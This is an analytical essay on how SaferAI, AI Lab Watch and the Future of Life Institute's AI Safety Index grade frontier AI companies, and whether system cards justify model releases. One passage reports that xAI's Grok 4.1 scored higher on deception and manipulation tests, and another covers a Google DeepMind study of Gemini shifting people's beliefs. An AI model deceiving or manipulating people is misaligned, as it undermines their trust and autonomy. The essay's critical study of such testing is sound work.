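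Anthropic explained the change when it replaced its policy on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old policy paired capability levels with required safeguards and committed the company to pause if the safeguards weren't ready before the next level. The new policy drops the promise to pause unilaterally. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads it as a promise to make a good argument for each decision, but objects, "They decide what is a good argument." A published argument can still be useful because outsiders can challenge it, but it doesn't commit the company in advance to a particular response to a test result.

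### Why the raters disagree about Meta

SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues quote AI Lab Watch's scores as 5% for Meta and 20% for Google DeepMind. In a July 2025 copy of AI Lab Watch's scorecard (AI Lab Watch, 2025), DeepMind has 21%, 16 points more than Meta. Risk assessment carried 27% of the weight, and DeepMind scored 29% on it against Meta's 1%, which accounts for about 7.6 of the 16 points. Support for safety research accounts for another four.

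SaferAI gives no credit for either of these unless the company commits to it in its framework. Meta's framework was more explicit about how its models might lead to catastrophe and about monitoring them after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on discretionary wording. So Google DeepMind, despite having done much more testing, scored a point below Meta, which had made slightly firmer promises. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades fit this explanation, with Google DeepMind ahead of Meta by C to D+ overall but only by C to C- on frameworks.

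The one-point lead means very little. Under the July 2025 weights, moving a company from 50% to 75% on a criterion weighted as heavily as go/no-go protocols changes its total by 0.4 points, so three such judgments could reverse the order. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people might score the same passage differently. Their paper also contains errors about as large as the lead. For example, it gives G42's governance score as 38% in one place and 42% in another, a difference that would move G42's total by a point.

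### How much weight the scores can bear

Low scores were to be expected, since the criteria come from industries like nuclear power and aviation, which had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational, and use the 51% figure to show that companies could already do much better. They suggest that governance is weak because companies haven't adopted known practices, whereas risk analysis may be weak because the methods don't exist yet. Part of their evidence is that even the best practices combined reach only 28% on risk analysis.

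That 28% appears to be a mistake, because it is OpenAI's own score. Meta scored higher than OpenAI on risk tolerance, and G42 scored 90% to OpenAI's 10% on describing the security a model needs. Combining the companies' best scores must give more than 28%, so the overall 51% is probably too low too. If so, copying each other could improve companies' risk analysis more than the paper implies. The stronger evidence that methods are missing is that no company scored above 10% on stating a tolerance as probability and severity, or on measurable standards for misuse safeguards.

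G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with a framework that SaferAI helped to write. The paper discloses this in a footnote as a contribution to the process, but SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, says in *The EU Code of Practice* that "we co-wrote" it. G42's scores affect the 51% but not the other companies' scores. G42 got 90% for having a management risk committee and the next best company got 25%, a difference that accounts for about one point of the 51% on the July 2025 weights. A framework written with SaferAI's help is likely to suit SaferAI's criteria, so G42's rank is weak evidence that it manages risk better than Meta or Google DeepMind.

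SaferAI also gives companies credit for having a commitment, whether or not it is a good one. The puzzling 125% threshold in Anthropic's bioweapon planning trial would count as a quantitative threshold if a company put it in a framework. SaferAI doesn't check whether companies keep their commitments either. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card. It still scored 75% for public disclosure of its risk assessments, tied with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft for the highest score of the twelve companies.

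## Grading the record with an expert panel

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on what they have done as well as what they have promised. One of its six grades is for risk assessment, which covers the tests a company ran on its current flagship model. Most of the evidence about those tests comes from system cards, so this grade is the most relevant to whether the cards justify a release.

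### How the panel arrives at a grade

For the July 2026 edition, staff at the Future of Life Institute compared nine companies on 37 indicators. They searched system cards, policies, research papers and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. They condensed the results into evidence sheets with a column for each company, and gave the sheets to seven outside experts.

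The experts gave each company a letter grade in each domain they knew well. The sheets describe roughly what each letter means. In risk assessment, a B calls for robust tests with good validity, and a D means fragmented tests with no external review. The criteria had no fixed weights, so one expert could grade mostly on biology tests and another on who had checked them. The staff averaged the experts' grades within each domain, counting a B as 3 and a C as 2, and then averaged the six domain scores.

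In December 2025, for example, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 3.18 for risk assessment, 2.43 for current harms, 2.65 for its safety framework, 1.22 for existential safety, 2.82 for governance and 3.74 for information sharing. The average is 2.67, a C+.

Even with a zero from the panel for risk assessment, Anthropic would have averaged 2.14, ahead of Google DeepMind's 2.08. The other five domains cover matters such as watermarks, whistleblowing policies and lobbying, and the July 2026 edition added military contracts. These may be good reasons to trust or distrust a company, but they are weak evidence of whether its tests support a release, so the Index's overall grade is not useful for judging system cards.

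### Risk-assessment grades in four editions

The earliest grades below come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024).

| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | F | F | D | D- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ | F | D+ | F |
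| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the three highest grades in every edition, and the gap between them and the rest is probably real. Changes between editions are much harder to interpret. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with the only biological risk trials using human participants. By December, Anthropic had no such trial for its latest model, and the institute listed this as a deterioration, yet Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B.

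A change in indicators can't explain that rise, because both editions used the same six for risk assessment. (The list had changed after 2024, when it included access for outside researchers after release but not elicitation.) But the flagship model was different, and two new experts had joined the panel. Only four people, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell, have served on all four panels.

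Expectations may have risen too. An A requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations, so a company that keeps running the same tests should get lower grades over time. In December 2025 the staff also began printing the EU Code's requirements beside the evidence, and in July 2026 they added American state laws. They told the experts not to treat these as a marking scheme, but seeing them could still make an expert stricter.

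Some grade changes are too small to mean anything. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C in July 2026 because its score went from 2.31 to 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. If one of the seven experts marks a company one full grade lower in one of the six domains, its overall score drops by about 0.02 (1/7 × 1/6). The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI a C in its scorecard and a C+ in the text. It also reports that OpenAI now leads in risk assessment, but it published only letter grades for that domain, and the top three companies all have a C+.

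### The missing link between test and risk

An unnamed expert's comment in the July 2025 edition is close to Stein-Perlman's main complaint. The expert wrote that reasoning explicitly linking a test to the risk, with limitations and qualifications, was "usually absent", and had "very low confidence" that companies would detect dangerous capabilities in time. The Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic, which had the best grade in the domain, to put this reasoning in its model cards.

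In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that "validity is weak", that companies hadn't adequately tested whether their results carry over to the real world, and that they lacked transparent threat models and clearly defined triggers for safeguards.

The findings overlap, but a missing explanation is a different fault from a weak test. The December verdict on validity also fits badly with the B grades for Anthropic and OpenAI, at least under the July 2026 description of a B.

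### Four system cards compared

The July 2026 evidence sheets are more useful than the grades for following up this complaint. In them, staff at the Future of Life Institute recorded what each company had decided about its model for each major risk, and why. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, but the four cards below show how much companies' arguments now differ.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology, which calls for safeguards, but below Critical, its top level. According to the staff, the model scored below preset numerical thresholds on the laboratory and design tests most relevant to Critical. This largely answers the complaint, because OpenAI identified the tests that mattered and higher scores would have counted against its conclusion. The same can't be said of the o3 card. However, the staff didn't record the thresholds or a reason why a model that scores below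 them can't give Critical help.

OpenAI's hacking decision may be an even better answer. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 below Critical because it couldn't independently produce working full-chain exploits, which combine several flaws to take over a system, against well-defended real targets. If the model produced one, that would refute the claim. OpenAI's case on AI research is weaker because it relies on the model being only modestly better than its predecessor at internal research tasks, which is reassuring only if the predecessor was well below the threshold.

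Anthropic gave two reasons for finding that Claude Opus 4.7 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research. First, there had been no sustained doubling in the speed of AI progress, as measured on Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI. Second, the model didn't seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made this second judgement by talking with employees and observing their work. Anthropic also ran benchmark tasks in AI research but didn't use them for the decision.

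This answers about half of the complaint. Readers know what the decision was based on, and they can dispute the first reason. (I expect a *sustained* doubling to show up only after it has gone on for a while, which is late for a warning.) But they can't check the second reason, and Anthropic didn't name any observation that would have changed the officer's mind. The judgement could still be better evidence than the benchmarks, since people who use a model every day see failures that a short test misses.

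Meta found that its Muse Spark model, without safeguards, met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It cleared the model because it judged that mitigations reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". This is a good answer on capability, because Meta accepted the high scores and described tests run without external tools as a lower bound. But the case for release depends on the mitigations. Scale AI and Handshake AI tested the model's resistance to harmful requests and jailbreaks, but the staff's summary contains no failure rate that would show how Meta concluded that the risk had fallen from high to moderate or lower.

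The complaint applies fully to xAI's card for Grok 4.1, which assigns the model no risk tier and so states no conclusion for the tests to support. xAI found the model's biology scores broadly similar to those of other models. The model's scores for deception and manipulation had both increased, but xAI had set no threshold for either, so the increases had no stated consequence.

The sheets contain no reasoning behind release decisions by DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Z.ai reported that its model scored 43.2% on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, but the staff noted that this was unrelated to risk assessment.

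### Thresholds and promises to pause

Preset numbers like OpenAI's remain unusual. The 2026 panel found, as SaferAI had, that thresholds in safety frameworks are rarely quantitative.

Even a clear threshold is less informative if the company no longer promises to act on it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause when their models approach danger. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on its competitors. One reviewer noted that OpenAI could adjust its requirements in response to rivals, and that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier commitment.

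In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But these offers apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop together on terms that everyone can verify. The companies haven't defined what would trigger such a pause or who would decide to end it. A reader who learns from a system card that a model has crossed a threshold therefore can't infer that any company will pause development.

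Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B- in the edition that criticised the company's retreat. The rise may be as small as 0.05 points, since Anthropic scored 2.65 in December and a B- starts at 2.7. The experts also liked the new policy's detail and its provision for outside review.

### Did companies really skip uplift trials?

In a human uplift trial, some people attempt a task with a model's help and others attempt it without. This directly measures how much the model helps, which can only be inferred from a written test. The Future of Life Institute reported that no company had run such a trial on its flagship model in the July 2026 Index, and one expert called this "a big threat vector".

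That is correct as worded, but it understates the evidence. The staff's own entry for Gemini 3.1 Pro describes a randomised trial in which Panoplia Laboratories tested whether language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with physical laboratory work more than the internet alone did. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated and partly funded the trial. Elsewhere in the sheets, the staff list the trial's preliminary results among the evidence for Google DeepMind's biology decision on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic had also run two trials on Opus 4.6, the predecessor of the model the panel graded.

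A trial on an older model has limited value. Even if Gemini 2.5 Pro gave novices no useful help, its successor might. But if it did help them, the successor probably would too, and Google DeepMind could act without waiting for another trial. The fairer criticism is that companies don't repeat these trials often enough to keep up with their releases.

Google DeepMind ran a controlled study of manipulation with human participants. Gemini 3.1 Pro's largest effect on beliefs was an odds ratio of 3.6, which matched its predecessor's and was below the company's alert threshold. But the study measured the model's effect on the people exposed to it, while the Index's uplift indicator concerns the help a model gives someone who wants to cause harm.

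### Outside testers and embedded assessors

The staff entered "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies under independent review of safety evaluations, by which they mean outsiders checking a company's own tests and its interpretation of them. Outsiders more often run separate tests. For example, Apollo Research, SecureBio, the security firm Irregular and government institutes in the United States and Britain all tested GPT-5.5.

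OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that no outside tester had continuous access for more than three weeks, and that the company had the final say on what went into the system card. The outside tests finished after OpenAI had begun using the model broadly inside the company, so they couldn't have informed that decision. Google DeepMind writes its own summaries of testers' findings. Both companies offer to pay testers and say that payment doesn't depend on the results.

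Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further since the panel finished grading. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

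OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

This is a serious reply to the panel. Someone with an employee's access could, for example, ask Anthropic's researchers whether they agree with the officer about how close a model is to replacing them, which a reader of a system card can't do. How much the arrangements help will depend on whether the assessors examine the companies' own tests and conclusions, and whether they publish in time. If OpenAI asks for a delay and the report comes out a month after a release, outsiders can't use it to judge that release beforehand.

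### How much weight the grades can bear

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and can't verify what companies tell it. A careful company that publishes little can look the same as a careless one. The staff left the protection of model weights out of the indicators because companies disclose so little about it, even though a release that depends on safeguards also depends on nobody stealing the model.

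The staff's summaries also contain inconsistencies. The July 2026 highlights credit Meta with bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) that cover catastrophic risks, but the evidence sheet describes the programme as restricted to privacy and security issues. The text calls OpenAI the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, but the sheet records that Meta finished its outside tests before broad internal use. Neither slip is large, but the experts work from these sheets, and an expert grading nine companies is unlikely to check every entry against the original card.

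The three raters are also not fully independent. The Index takes its framework indicators and some of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, and part of its record of safety research from AI Lab Watch. Agreement between the Index and SaferAI about a framework is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential so that experts can be candid, but this means outsiders can't tell whether the experts agreed. A C+ average could come from seven grades of C+ or from three A's, three D's and a D+. Publishing the highest and lowest grade in each domain would fix much of this problem without identifying anyone.

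Confidentiality also makes it easy to overstate how widely the experts share a view. In the detailed findings of July 2026, one reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In the summary, the Future of Life Institute attributed this judgment to "reviewers" and applied it to all four companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) then presented it as the view of the panel. The other experts may agree, but the published record shows only one who said so.

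The Index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is an advocacy organisation, and this affects the Index in at least one direct way. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company answered the Institute's survey and whether it endorsed the Institute's statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. With equal weights, these would make up about 3% of the overall grade and none of the grade for risk assessment. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, also told readers of the July 2025 edition that legally binding standards were "the only solution". Low grades can show that companies fall short of the panel's standards, but not that binding rules are the only remedy. In its favour, the Institute leaves the grading to outside experts and publishes the evidence sheets, without which readers couldn't find the inconsistencies.

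Grades also depend on the experts' own standards. In comments the Future of Life Institute published with the first edition, Stuart Russell said that no company's safety work provided any quantitative guarantee, and that the current approach to AI might never support one. An expert who believes this could reasonably give a C to the best system card anyone now knows how to write.
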